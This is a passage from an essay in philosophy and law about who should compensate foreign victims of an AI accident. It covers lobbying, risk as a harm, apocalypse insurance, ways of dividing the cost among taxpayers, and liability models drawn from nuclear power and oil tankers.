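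Political spending could help keep AI off the ballot. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, on AI and many other issues. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors light regulation. The network said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 midterms. Meta put $65 million into its own committees for state races. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safety rules.

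These are large sums for one issue, but small compared with the 10.8 billion dollars that the research firm AdImpact expected all campaigns to spend on advertising in the midterms. They probably matter most in a few races. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. A legislator elsewhere who saw this might decide not to sponsor a similar law. Her constituents could still vote for or against her, but they would lose the chance to vote on the law. Anthropic's money does not fully restore that chance, because two groups of companies would then be deciding which AI policies voters hear about.

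Still, wealthy industries have long influenced American policy on medicine, banking and energy. If an industry's greater wealth freed citizens from the costs of a public decision, they would owe nothing for most of what their government does. A better test is whether citizens have less influence over AI than over other matters they already pay for.

Attempts to override state laws could put them in that position. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December supporters tried again and failed to attach a similar measure to a defense bill. A few days later President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI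 laws in court and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from some states.

The Senate vote is good evidence that organized citizens can defeat the industry's allies. The executive order is evidence against their influence, since it pursued a similar aim without a vote in Congress. But a national rule is not unfair just because it replaces a state one. Californians have no special right to write the rules for the whole country, and voters everywhere elect Congress and the president. It would be unfair to stop citizens from influencing the rules through their states without giving them a comparable chance at the federal level. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If the federal government overrode that law without replacing it, and later taxed Californians to pay for an accident the law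 might have prevented, people who had campaigned for the law would have a strong complaint.

Secrecy is a more basic obstacle, because citizens cannot argue about a danger they have never heard of. A Stanford-led team scores AI companies on how much they disclose about things like their training data and their models' effects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though the team had also changed its questions. Companies have also discouraged insiders from talking. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and said they could otherwise lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the demand after journalists revealed it.

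Voters do not need to see everything inside a company. A company can keep its code from competitors and still disclose that its system failed a safety test. Voters also know in general that companies keep secrets, and they can demand disclosure. If Congress openly debated a disclosure law and rejected it, voters would share some responsibility for staying uninformed. They would share much less if the companies had lied to Congress about their test results.

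### Which taxpayers meet both conditions

The clearest case of a citizen who both gains from AI companies and can influence them is a well-paid American who owns shares, uses AI at work and can vote. She gains far more than 400 dollars, and she can join campaigns like the one that persuaded the Senate in 2025. The companies' money and secrecy make her influence weaker than it should be, but it is probably no weaker than her influence over banking rules. If taxpayers had to bail out a bank, few people would excuse her from paying because bankers had lobbied Congress.

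Others fail to meet one of the conditions. The renter in Ohio and a 24-year-old programmer who cannot find a job because of AI can both vote, but they may have gained nothing overall. The foreign engineer may earn a large salary from the industry but cannot vote in federal elections. Neither can about four million Americans with felony convictions. The roughly 700,000 residents of Washington, D.C., pay federal income tax and help elect the president, but have no voting member of Congress. People without a vote can still write to newspapers and join protests, though few people would call that a fair chance if everyone else could also vote.

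The benefit condition would hold for many more people if the gains reached them directly. Alaska saves part of its oil revenue in a public fund and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. If Americans received a similar payment from AI companies' profits, the renter would benefit from the industry unless it cost her more than the payment.

The influence condition would be easier to meet if Congress held a recorded vote on who should pay for AI accidents abroad, after companies had published their safety tests and before an accident happened. Voters would then know which representatives had accepted the risk and could replace them at the next election. They would not need a vote on every new system, since even Miller's workers, who chose the process, did not approve each barrel of chemicals. But a vote in Congress would not help people who cannot take part in elections.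 Until they can, and until more of the gains reach people like the renter, the cooperative practice model justifies charging some American taxpayers but not all of them.

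## Paying foreigners who are endangered but not yet harmed

If there is some chance every year that an AI company will do 60 billion dollars of damage abroad, people in other countries live with that danger all the time, even though most years will pass without such damage. Their governments might ask the host state to pay something now rather than wait for an accident. Taxpayers may find the request odd, since nobody has lost anything yet. The law mostly supports their view, because a person usually cannot sue for negligence over mere exposure to a risk. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) challenges this rule.

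### A danger that nobody notices

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe imagines Adam sitting on a park bench. Without his knowledge, Beth has pointed a gun at him and wired it to fire if a lottery machine with twenty balls draws number 13. Suppose another number comes out, Beth packs up, and Adam goes home without ever learning what happened. A woman whose bank runs a faulty AI system would be in a similar position if engineers repaired the fault before it harmed her and nobody told her, though the company, unlike Beth, was trying to do something useful.

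Hardly anyone doubts that Beth acted wrongly, but philosophers disagree about whether Adam was harmed. In *Is Risk a Harm?*, Finkelstein (2003) argues that he was, because people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks and Beth set back that interest even though the gun never fired. Beth also thwarted his preference not to be in danger.

In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends the view that unwanted risks can harm people, while acknowledging that it is unpopular. A common objection is that most people want to avoid risks only because they want to avoid injuries. Someone who wants snow only so that she can ski gains nothing from a snowfall if she stays indoors. Similarly, Adam seems to lose nothing from a risk that never injures him.

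Oberdiek (2012) argues in *The Moral Significance of Risking* that people exposed to a risk lose some freedom. Someone who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from people who happen to go another way. The law professor Anthony Sebok objects in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, that a risk "limits" a person's options only metaphorically, because the person still has as many options as before.

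The legal philosopher Stephen Perry denies that a risk is a harm in itself. He thinks that people's interest in avoiding risks derives from certain core interests, such as not being injured. On this view, one person can violate another's rights by endangering them, without harming them. Perry also points out that the size of a risk depends on what we assume the person imposing it ought to have known, whereas a harm such as a broken leg doesn't depend on what anyone knew.

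Rowe also imagines that someone who knows every detail of the lottery machine can predict that number 13 won't come out. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew of this prediction would not pay a cent to have the machine switched off. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that if such a perfect prediction is possible, Adam was never objectively at risk, so the example doesn't show anything about real risks. This answers the example well, but it may not help the bank's customer. If a perfect predictor could have known that the engineers would find the fault in time, then on Stefánsson's account she was never objectively at risk either.

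Perry and Rowe seem to have the stronger argument. But even if the customer suffered no harm, someone might still owe her something for the danger.

### A payment or a guarantee

The philosopher David McCarthy holds that people have a right not to have risks of harm imposed on them, and that anyone who infringes this right owes compensation. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend this view and explain two ways to pay. One is to pay the expected cost immediately, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Someone who faces a 1 in 10 chance of losing 100 dollars would receive 10 dollars. The other is to guarantee full compensation if the loss occurs. A person who can rely on this guarantee has prospects no worse than before, so the guarantee compensates her even if she never receives any money.

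People who disagree about whether a risk is a harm can therefore agree on guaranteeing compensation. Someone who thinks that only harm matters will want to pay only those whom the accident hurts, and a guarantee pays no one else. But it has to be made before the accident, by someone able to pay. The AI company and its insurers can cover only a third of the damage, so they can guarantee only that much. If the host state promised to cover the rest, its taxpayers would be helping the endangered foreigners before anyone was hurt.

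A guarantee is not enough when money would come too late. In a case that Handfield and Pisciotta take from McCarthy, an experiment at a hospital accidentally exposes a visitor named Jones to radiation. The exposure slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer, and she won't know for some time whether she has it. No sum could make up for her death, but she might have accepted the small extra risk for a reasonable payment. It makes sense to pay at once for dangers of this kind.

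### Risks that cancel out

Nobody could pay for every risk they impose, since anyone who drives a car endangers other people. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) proposes a way to decide which risks call for compensation. Two planes flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so if they collide and neither pilot was careless, neither owes the other anything. People in the houses below don't endanger the planes, so if a plane falls on a house, the pilot or owner must pay even if the pilot flew with care. Fletcher's principle is that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk. Society may still need to let planes fly, in which case compensation takes the place of the security that people on the ground lack. But he would compensate only people who are injured, so his theory supports a guarantee of compensation for injuries rather than a yearly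 payment for being endangered.

By this reasoning, the United States and China are like the two planes, since each has companies whose AI systems could damage the other's banks. Malawi, which has no such companies, is more like the house. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that rich countries build most of the technology, while its effects will fall disproportionately on poorer countries with weak institutions. Not all these effects would call for compensation. If automation in rich countries takes away export jobs, the loss may be more like that of the baker who lost customers to a better baker.

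One objection is that every country endangers others, so the risks may roughly cancel out. Malawi's farms, for instance, could be the source of a new animal disease. Fletcher makes a similar allowance for household pets, because most neighbors impose the same small risks on each other, but not for an unruly horse brought into a city. An AI system that could do 60 billion dollars of damage seems more like the horse.

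Others think reciprocity is the wrong test. Slavny (2024) argues in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* that it matters more who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. The host state's parliament can demand safety tests, while a depositor in Malawi can't, which is a reason for the state to pay. But the benefits foreigners receive may be a reason against paying them. A bank in Malawi that bought the system to save money has a weaker claim than one that never used it but lost its records through a shared payment network.

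Fletcher's picture also fits the host country's citizens badly, because they face the same danger. A system that can corrupt bank records abroad can usually corrupt them at home. This does not excuse the state. A drunk driver endangers himself too, but he still has to compensate a pedestrian he hits, because the pedestrian did not endanger him. Ordinary citizens, however, are not in the driver's position, and the campaigner against the AI company is more like a passenger who kept asking him to slow down. The company endangered both her and the depositor in Malawi, and she differs from him or her mainly in having a vote on the rules and perhaps a share of the gains. Those are the conditions of Miller's cooperative practice model, so reciprocity adds little to the case for making the campaigner pay.

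The shared danger also suggests that voters did not simply push a risk onto foreigners. But if the host country banned the system at home and let the company sell it abroad, as European countries have let manufacturers export pesticides that their own farmers may not use, its citizens would be much more like people who fly over other people's houses and live somewhere else.

### Sixty cents a year

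If the accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, its expected cost is 60 million dollars a year, or 60 cents for each of the host country's 100 million taxpayers. If the two million people in danger could be identified, each could receive 30 dollars a year. But if the accident could hit any two million out of two billion people, each of the two billion would be due 3 cents, and sending the money would cost far more than that. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest a hybrid for such cases, in which those who impose a risk contribute its expected cost but only people who are hurt receive the money.

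The company and its insurers should pay first, and the state should guarantee the remaining expected cost of 40 million dollars, or 40 cents per taxpayer.

Over a thousand years, these premiums of 40 cents a year add up to the same 400 dollars that each taxpayer would owe after the accident. But taxpayers have less to complain about, partly because they know of the charge in advance. If they think it is too high, they can vote for stricter inspections or a ban while there is still time to prevent the accident. Recent immigrants and people who have just started work pay only for the years in which they are taxpayers, whereas a bill after the accident falls on whoever is paying tax at the time. The charge is also small enough that most people who gain anything from the industry gain more than they pay.

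None of this would persuade a strict individualist such as Steinhoff, who would presumably excuse an outvoted citizen even from 40 cents. A small unfair charge is still unfair, but it takes a weaker reason to justify 40 cents than 400 dollars. The renter in Ohio who gained nothing from AI still has a complaint, though a government could exempt people like her at little cost.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows whether the chance is really 1 in 1,000. If it is 1 in 100, the full premium is 6 dollars per taxpayer instead of 60 cents, and if it is 1 in 10,000, it is 6 cents. Car insurers can work from millions of past accidents, but there is no such record for AI accidents on this scale. The accident might also happen before the state has saved enough. If the state saved the 60 million dollars each year, it would have 600 million after ten years, a hundredth of the damage. An insurer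 that kept 60 billion dollars available from the start would charge more than the expected cost, but even at five times that cost, the premium would be only 3 dollars per taxpayer.

This approach fails for an accident that kills everyone. If the chance is again 1 in 1,000 a year and each of the world's roughly 8 billion lives is valued at 1 million dollars, the expected cost is 8 trillion dollars a year, or 80,000 dollars for each taxpayer in the host country. (US government agencies commonly value a life at more than 10 million dollars when they assess safety rules.) Taxpayers could not pay this every year, and a guarantee would be worthless because nobody would be left to collect on it.

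### Apocalypse insurance

Some people who worry about such a disaster have proposed that AI developers buy "apocalypse insurance". Developers would pay the people they endanger in advance, and would owe more the more recklessly they behaved. An ordinary policy would not work, because an insurer could sell cover against the end of the world very cheaply, knowing that it would never have to pay a claim. The proposal rests on the libertarian argument that a company takes something from other people, much as a thief does, when it keeps the profits from a gamble and leaves them with the losses. On this view, the company should pay them enough to accept the risk, or stop. The proposal's advocates don't expect any government to adopt it, and mainly want to show that developers are not paying for the risks they take.

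One reply tries to calculate the premium. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate among forecasters with outstanding records was a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. If the world is worth twenty times its annual output, AI developers would owe about 100 billion dollars a year until then. This figure is far too low because it leaves out the value of human life. But by the same arithmetic, anyone whose actions had a 1 in 25 million chance of ending the world would owe a million dollars a year, and it is hard to say who that would include. Some critics worry that officials with the power to price such remote dangers would use it against activities they disliked.

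Others point out that people would demand very different sums. A poor person might accept a considerable risk of death for a million dollars, while a billionaire might refuse any amount. If everyone had to agree, a single refusal would stop the project. Governments don't ask every household before they let planes fly overhead. But if a government sets the price and people have to accept it, the payment is no longer a trade between the company and the people it endangers.

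Developers might also offer to pay with wealth they don't have yet. A company could promise humanity 91 percent instead of 90 percent of whatever a superintelligent system produces. In theory, the extra 1 percent could be worth more than any premium, but promising it would cost the company nothing now and would not reduce the danger. But if regulators refused such promises, the premiums might stop a project that was very likely to do enormous good.

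These difficulties give a host state reason to prevent the worst risks rather than put a price on them. If no affordable premium could compensate people for the danger of extinction, a government that takes the danger seriously should delay the project until it is much safer. Sending 60 cents per taxpayer abroad would not make the project acceptable before then.

The argument works better for the 60-billion-dollar accident, where most victims would survive and could use the money. If the state lets the company operate with cover for only 20 billion dollars, people abroad carry the rest of the risk, worth 40 million dollars a year, without being paid for it. In effect, they subsidize the company, though the subsidy appears in no budget.

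The state could end the subsidy by making the company buy full insurance, so that shareholders and customers would pay for the risk. If parliament would rather keep the industry's costs down, it could guarantee the 40 billion itself, and taxpayers could weigh the cost of 40 cents each a year against whatever they gain. If the state does neither and the accident happens after ten years, each taxpayer will have saved only 4 dollars, which is a poor reason to charge her 400. A guarantee given at the start would be a better reason, because the state would have promised the victims compensation and she would have had ten years to vote against it.

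## Dividing the bill among citizens

A host state that owes 40 billion dollars could charge every taxpayer a flat 400 dollars, or it could charge people according to their income, their part in what went wrong, or what they gained from the industry. Some people who would reject a flat charge might accept one of the alternatives.

To compare the rules, suppose the richest tenth of taxpayers (10 million people) earn 40 percent of the country's income and receive 80 percent of its gains from AI. Suppose also that the officials and lobbyists to blame for weak regulation can pay a total of 2 billion dollars.

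| Rule | Average bill in the richest tenth | Average bill for everyone else | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $400 | $400 | Nothing |
| In proportion to income | $1,600 | $267 | Nothing |
| In proportion to benefit | $3,200 | $89 | Nothing |
| According to blame | Nothing, except for the culprits | Nothing, except for the culprits | $38 billion |

### What each rule has going for it

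Pasternak once defended equal sharing, the last resort on her checklist, by appealing to solidarity. When several people push a car out of the mud, each feels they deserve the same thanks because they see themselves as equal partners. Collins answers that the least helpful of them would do nothing wrong by telling the driver to thank the others more. And if they push the car too far and run over the driver's cat, the man who stood in front to check that the way was clear should accept more than an equal share of the driver's anger. These cases suggest that solidarity does not require equal shares, though it may permit them.

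A better argument for equal shares is that they require no inquiry into anyone's income, conduct or gains, so people have little to misreport. But equal shares are harder on the poor, since 400 dollars can be a month's food for someone poor and only the price of a dinner out for someone rich. Britain's poll tax, a largely flat charge for local services, led to riots and mass refusal to pay, and the government replaced it in 1993.

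Charging citizens by income raises the money with the least hardship and uses a tax system that already exists. But income has no connection with the accident. A surgeon who campaigned for stricter inspections would pay several times as much as a junior lobbyist who helped to defeat them.

Charging citizens according to their blame would fix that. Huseby thinks that states should distinguish supporters of a wrongful policy from its opponents wherever they can do so without causing greater problems. The main drawback, as the table shows, is that the culprits cannot pay for most of the damage. Charging by blame would also make some foreigners liable. Huseby imagines two states that consider fighting an unjust war, and only one does. He thinks that people who supported the war in the state that stayed out should be at least as liable as blameless citizens of the state that fought. By the same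 reasoning, foreigners who campaigned for equally weak AI rules at home, but were lucky, should pay before the host state's blameless taxpayers do.

People closer to the harm are also not necessarily more to blame for it. *Distributing Reparation Costs within a Democratic State*, a conference paper, gives the hypothetical example of soldiers who volunteered for an unjust war that they reasonably believed was just. They are not to blame, but they would owe more than other citizens if costs were divided by contribution to the war. The paper finds this excessively harsh, though it concludes that solidarity and reciprocity support making the shares more equal, not fully equal. In the AI case, the 20 inspectors who had to do the work of 200 were closer to the accident than any voter, but it would be cruel to charge them more than the people who refused to pay for the other 180.

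Charging citizens by how much they benefited is attractive because nobody has to end up worse off than if the industry had never existed. This works best where the gains pass through the treasury. *Incorporating Responsibility*, a proposal on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, would make Delaware's taxpayers cover what its bankrupt companies owe to people they injured, partly because states like Delaware earn billions in incorporation fees. Gains from AI are harder to measure because they mostly reach people through shares, salaries and useful products. Collins suggests that progressive taxation, which takes a larger share of higher incomes, is often a good proxy for benefit when a wrong has enriched the economy in general.

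### The furniture movers

Each rule has some merit, which suggests combining them. Collins combines them in source-tracking, the rule that the costs of a state's duty should fall on citizens according to what gave rise to the duty. She develops it through the case of the five teenagers whose bookcase broke a child's foot. Tim was chatting and not watching his step. Dawn had done warm-up stretches, worn heavy shoes and craned her neck to see the stairs. Collins thinks that if the group owes the child something only because of the carelessness, Tim should pay the whole bill and Dawn nothing.

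One could reply that members should share such bills as a kind of insurance, since any of them might stumble one day. Collins points out that Dawn has little reason to insure Tim, because Tim can control whether he watches his feet and has less reason to do so if his friends will help pay.

Now suppose the group should help the child both because one of its members was careless and because it is able to help, and the first reason is twice as strong as the second. Collins first assigns two thirds of the cost to wrongdoing and the remaining third to capacity. She then divides each part among the members according to how far that reason applies to them. On a medical bill of 900 dollars, Tim would owe 600 for stumbling. The friends would share the other 300 according to their means, so if Dawn had half of the group's savings, she would owe 150 dollars even though she was careful.

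Whether an American who marched against the Iraq War should help pay for aid to Iraqis depends on why the United States owes the aid. She has a good objection to paying if the only reason is that the invasion was wrong. But if the country owes aid because it is able to help, she should pay because she is able to help too.

### When the guilty cannot pay

The method has a problem when a reason applies to the state but to hardly any of its citizens. If a state committed a grave wrong 200 years ago, everyone who took part is dead. The state may still owe compensation, but under source-tracking no citizen can be charged for the wrong. This leaves a shortfall, the part of a group's debt that no member has an individual reason to pay. Stilz and Pasternak both treat shortfalls as a reason to reject this kind of division.

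Collins first argues that shortfalls are rarer than they seem. Even the poor organization behind the Erebus crash must have consisted of things people did, such as turning a blind eye, believing implausible excuses or failing to challenge a colleague. Those people should bear some of the cost, though they may be hard to find.

Collins proposes topping up to cover the rest. Suppose Australia owes Aboriginal people 1 billion dollars, with 50 percent of the debt based on past wrongdoing, 30 percent on capacity to repair relations and 20 percent on benefit from the harm. Suppose also, contrary to fact, that no living Australian did anything wrong. Collins then drops wrongdoing and keeps the other two reasons in the same ratio, so capacity accounts for 60 percent of the cost and benefit for 40 percent.

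She allows this move only if the remaining reasons justify the full payment by themselves. If capacity and benefit justify only half a billion, only half a billion is due. Without this limit, topping up would be a way to charge people for a wrong they did not commit while calling the charge something else.

### The 40 billion dollars, source by source

Applying the method to the residual bill takes several assumptions, and a reader could dispute any of them:

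1. The state owes the whole 40 billion.
2. Half of the case for this debt (20 billion) is that its regulators failed, a quarter (10 billion) is that the country benefited from the industry, and a quarter (10 billion) is that it can afford to pay.
3. The richest tenth receive 80 percent of the gains and 40 percent of the income, and income measures ability to pay.
4. Only the officials and lobbyists were at fault, and they can pay 2 billion.
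5. Benefit and capacity are strong enough to carry everything else.
6. All 100 million taxpayers are liable, with no exemptions.

The 20 billion in the second assumption measures how strong a reason is, so it does not have to equal the $25 billion of damage that a proper inspection would have prevented.

The culprits pay 2 billion of the 20 billion assigned to regulatory failure, which leaves a shortfall of 18 billion. Benefit and capacity have equal weight, so the shortfall adds 9 billion to each part, bringing each to 19 billion. The richest tenth owe 80 percent of the benefit part, or 15.2 billion, and 40 percent of the capacity part, or 7.6 billion. That comes to 22.8 billion, or about 2,280 dollars each. The other 90 million taxpayers owe the remaining 15.2 billion, or about 169 dollars each.

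Compared with a flat 400 dollars, the lower-earning nine-tenths of taxpayers save an average of about 231 dollars each, and the top tenth pay, on average, almost six times the flat amount. The renter in Ohio who gained nothing from AI would owe nothing for the benefit part. If she earned half the average for the lower group, her share of the capacity part would be about 63 dollars.

The weights are moral judgments, and Collins accepts that people will rarely agree on exact numbers, but some weights affect taxpayers' bills more than others. If benefit counts for 15 billion dollars and capacity for 5 billion, and the shortfall is split in the same ratio, the richest tenth pay about 2,660 dollars each and the rest pay 127. If the two weights are reversed, the figures are 1,900 and 211. Changing the weight of regulatory failure may change nothing. If it rises from 20 billion to 30 billion, with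 5 billion each for benefit and capacity, the culprits still have only 2 billion, so the other 38 billion is still divided equally between benefit and capacity, and every taxpayer's bill stays the same. How badly the regulators failed may decide whether the state owes the money, but it has almost no effect on which innocent taxpayers pay it.

The fifth assumption is the most doubtful. Charging the richest tenth for benefit means taking an average of 1,520 dollars from each of them, which requires that they gained at least that much. If the industry is worth 300 dollars a year to the average taxpayer, they gained 2,400 dollars each in a single year, which is more than enough. But if only the gains from the wrong itself count, and these were 10 dollars per taxpayer, charges for benefit can cover only 1 billion of the 19 billion dollars assigned to them. Charges based on capacity would then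 have to cover 37 billion, and the bills would be about 1,560 dollars each for the richest tenth and 249 for everyone else.

It is not clear that capacity can justify charging a state's own citizens in particular, because taxpayers in other rich countries can afford to help too. Collins considers a similar problem about Myanmar's persecuted Rohingya minority. Suppose that generations from now the persecutors are dead, Australia is best able to help the Rohingya, Bangladesh has the closest ties to them, and China has gained most from their mistreatment. It seems wrong for Myanmar's duty to pass to these countries. Collins again appeals to repair, arguing that Australia may owe the Rohingya more help in general, but that Myanmar has to mend its own relationship with them.

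She therefore allows topping up only where the state has a damaged relationship with the victims and enough of its members share in it. Her example is the relationship between white and Black Americans, in which individuals' distrust and the state's treatment of people reinforce each other. An AI accident fits this condition less well. A depositor in Malawi who lost her savings may no longer trust the host country's regulators, but she probably has no quarrel with its ordinary citizens. She wants her money back, and money from Norway would replace it just as well. The argument from repair supports an apology and a serious contribution from the host country, but it is hard to see how it could justify 19 billion dollars, let alone 37 billion. If benefit and capacity could together support only 30 billion, the victims would go without the other 8 billion.

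Collins has since changed the method somewhat. In *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, she argues that members who were implicated in a wrong, by carrying it out, endorsing it or failing to act, should pay more than those who were not. The others may still owe something because they benefited or can repair relationships. On this version, voters who cheered the weak rules might pay part of the 18 billion before anyone else covers the rest. She also now counts people as members of a democratic state only if they have a role in governing it, including the right to vote. The foreign engineer is then not a member, though she may have gained more from AI than most voters. It would be odd to excuse her from the part of the bill based on benefit, since her gain counts the same whether or not she is a member.

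### Who should be exempt

The campaigner against the company has the most obvious claim to an exemption. Source-tracking already meets part of that claim, because it charges her nothing on the basis of blame. But an average taxpayer outside the richest tenth owes 169 dollars, and about 80 of those dollars only cover what the culprits could not pay. She might object to that part of the bill and accept the remaining 89 dollars.

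In *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, Collins argues that citizens of a democracy do wrong if they silently acquiesce in what their state did, but not if they publicly disavow it. A protest or petition can be enough, even after the event, but private disapproval is not. This may be a reasonable account of who has done wrong, but a tax office could not use it to divide the bill, because citizens would disavow the policy to avoid paying.

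Exempting dissenters would also be expensive for the remaining taxpayers. If the 45 percent of citizens who voted for compulsory insurance were excused, and they were spread evenly across income groups, the average bill for everyone else would rise from 169 to 307 dollars, and from 2,280 to about 4,150 dollars in the richest tenth. Since the ballot was secret, far more than 45 percent would probably claim to have voted for the insurance.

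American courts have dealt with a similar problem in claims for religious exemptions. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to excuse an Amish employer from social security taxes, reasoning that the tax system could not function if religious groups could challenge it over how the government spent the money. Where the law allows religious exemptions, claimants must sincerely hold the belief. Wang (2023), in *Religion as Disobedience*, reviewed nearly 350 federal appeals cases and found that the courts accepted claimants' sincerity 93 percent of the time. Claimants without a lawyer were almost 800 percent more likely to fail the sincerity test.

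These figures do not show that many claimants lied, since people who invent a belief may seldom appeal. *Questioning Sincerity*, published by the Stanford Law Review, is more hopeful, citing the courts' long experience with men who claimed to be conscientious objectors to avoid military service. But the courts could question those men individually, and no country could hold millions of hearings with 80 dollars at stake in each. If it tried, people who could afford a lawyer would do best. Sincerity is also a poor test of whether a claim has merit, since Schwenkenbecher's conspiracy theorists are sincere.

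A government could instead accept only evidence from before the accident, such as testimony to parliament or a signed petition. This would be easier to check, but people would sign petitions indiscriminately once they knew a signature might save them money. It would also favor people with time for politics over a night-shift nurse who would have agreed with the petition but never saw it. It is probably better to give dissenters no exemption and admit that some of them have a fair complaint.

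The poor are much easier to exempt, because the tax office already knows what people earn. Excusing the poorest fifth of taxpayers would cost at most $3.4 billion, or about $42 for each remaining taxpayer. Most of those excused would have gained little from AI, so the exemption fits both parts of the bill. If some of the victims are well off, Huseby's objection to making the poor compensate the rich also supports the exemption.

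People who lost work to AI also have a strong claim to be excused. The industry made them worse off, and many have little income left. But the cause of a job loss is hard to prove. A company that dismisses 50 programmers may have bought an AI system, lost a large customer and moved some work abroad in the same year. Officials running Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US program for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, faced the same problem. They had to investigate whether imports had contributed importantly to the losses at each workplace. A simpler rule would excuse anyone whose earnings had fallen sharply, whatever the reason. That would include some people who had taken a year off to travel, but this is a smaller problem than having to decide what caused every dismissal.

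Children have no income, so an income tax does not need to exempt them. Nobody seriously suggests that they share the blame. They may still bear some of the cost, depending on how the government raises the money.

### Who ends up paying

Pasternak suggests that states usually let the costs of their wrongs fall roughly equally on the population. Collins replies that the burden is almost never equal, even when nobody intends the inequality. A government can cover a cost of 40 billion dollars by raising taxes, borrowing or cutting spending, and each option burdens different people.

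An income tax comes closest to the division worked out above, in which the richest tenth provide 60 percent of what taxpayers pay. In the United States, the highest-earning tenth already pay roughly 70 percent of federal income tax. A surcharge that raised everyone's income tax by the same percentage would therefore take a little more from them than source-tracking would. A sales tax would take less from them than source-tracking would, because poorer households spend a larger share of their income. The person who hands over a tax does not always bear its cost. For example, most economists think that when a government taxes employers for each worker, workers bear much of the cost through lower wages.

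Borrowing moves the cost to later taxpayers. If the state borrowed the 40 billion dollars at 4 percent interest over 30 years, it would pay about 2.3 billion a year, or 23 dollars per taxpayer, and 69 billion in total. A man of 75 who voted against the insurance law might pay for a few years, while the five-year-old would still be helping to repay the debt at 35. The interest would go to bondholders, and wealthy people own many of the bonds, so the richest tenth would get some of their money back. The rise in interest rates that Collins worries about would be slight, since the loan would be small relative to a large economy.

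Spending cuts can be the most unequal method. Suppose the government cuts 40 billion dollars from a health program that 10 million people rely on. They lose an average of 4,000 dollars each in benefits, while other taxpayers may notice nothing. If the patients are mostly poor, the people an exemption was meant to protect lose ten times the flat charge. Children likewise bear the cost if the money comes out of schools.

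Governments are tempted to cut spending because nobody has to vote for a new tax, and a health department that loses funding rarely has to explain that the money went to foreign depositors. A government that has promised to spare certain people should therefore raise the money through a separate, temporary surcharge on income tax and leave its other budgets alone. Taxpayers would see the amount on their tax returns and know what it was for, even if they thought it too high.

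## Schemes that split the cost between companies and taxpayers

A government can arrange in advance for the company, its insurers, its competitors or its customers to pay before taxpayers do. Countries already do this for nuclear power and oil tankers. Existing schemes differ widely in how soon taxpayers have to contribute, and some never require them to.

### The order of payment in the 2006 principles

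The international project on lawful but dangerous activities ended in the International Law Commission's non-binding *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), although its rapporteur had once wanted states to be liable without fault. The principles assume that the host state did everything it should have done to prevent the accident. Charging taxpayers is hardest to justify in this case, because the state owes nothing under the ordinary rules.

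Under principle 4, each state should make the operator of the dangerous activity liable, and this liability "should not require proof of fault". The state should also require the operator to carry insurance or other financial security and, in appropriate cases, require the industry to set up a common fund. If these measures do not provide adequate compensation, the host state "should also ensure that additional financial resources are made available".

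Taxpayers don't necessarily have to fund the last step. The commission wrote in its commentary, "The State itself is not necessarily obliged to pay such compensation." The state must ensure that money is available, and the commentary lists several possible sources: the national budget, a pool financed by operators or direct beneficiaries, and a tax on the industry's customers. The commission had rather specialized industries in mind for the customer tax, but that tax might also suit AI, which has few leading developers and hundreds of millions of users. A host state could therefore follow principle 4 without charging anyone who has nothing to do with AI.

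The commission also accepts that "adequate" compensation can be less than full, if it is not arbitrary or grossly out of proportion to the damage. It allows states to cap what an operator owes, partly as a fair exchange for making the operator pay without proof of fault, but warns that a cap set too low could become a "licence to pollute or cause injury to others".

Under principle 8, victims abroad should get the same treatment as victims at home. But the principles cover only activities that may do harm through their "physical consequences". That might include an AI system that blacked out a foreign power grid, but probably not one that corrupted bank records. The principles therefore probably wouldn't apply to most of the $60 billion of damage in the invented case, though they could serve as a model for rules that would.

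Oil tankers have had an industry fund of this kind for decades. The shipowner pays up to a limit, which is 89.77 million special drawing rights (SDR) for the largest ships. An SDR is an International Monetary Fund unit of account worth roughly 1.40 dollars. A fund financed by companies that receive oil by sea then brings the total to as much as 203 million SDR. Some countries have joined a further fund, also financed by oil companies. Taxpayers do not contribute, so when the money runs out, the victims normally bear the remaining costs.

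### Layers of money for a nuclear accident

Nuclear law uses taxpayers' money to compensate for accidents, up to fixed limits. One example is the Brussels Supplementary Convention, a treaty among European countries. Under the amended text published by the UK government, the operator's insurance or other security provides at least the first 700 million euros. The country where the plant stands then fills any gap up to 1.2 billion euros from public funds. If that isn't enough, all the member states together contribute up to 300 million more. They divide 35 percent of this last layer according to the size of their economies, so even members without reactors contribute a little because they can afford to. The other 65 percent depends on the power of each member's reactors, so countries with many reactors pay mostly because they run the same kind of risk.

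A parliament can reduce the amount its taxpayers cover by making operators liable for more. French operators are liable for 700 million euros (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits*, 2026), and French taxpayers would cover the next 500 million. Belgium makes its operators liable for the full 1.2 billion, so Belgian taxpayers would owe only their part of the shared layer. Britain set its operators' liability at 700 million in 2022 and has been raising it by 100 million a year, so it should reach 1.2 billion in 2027.

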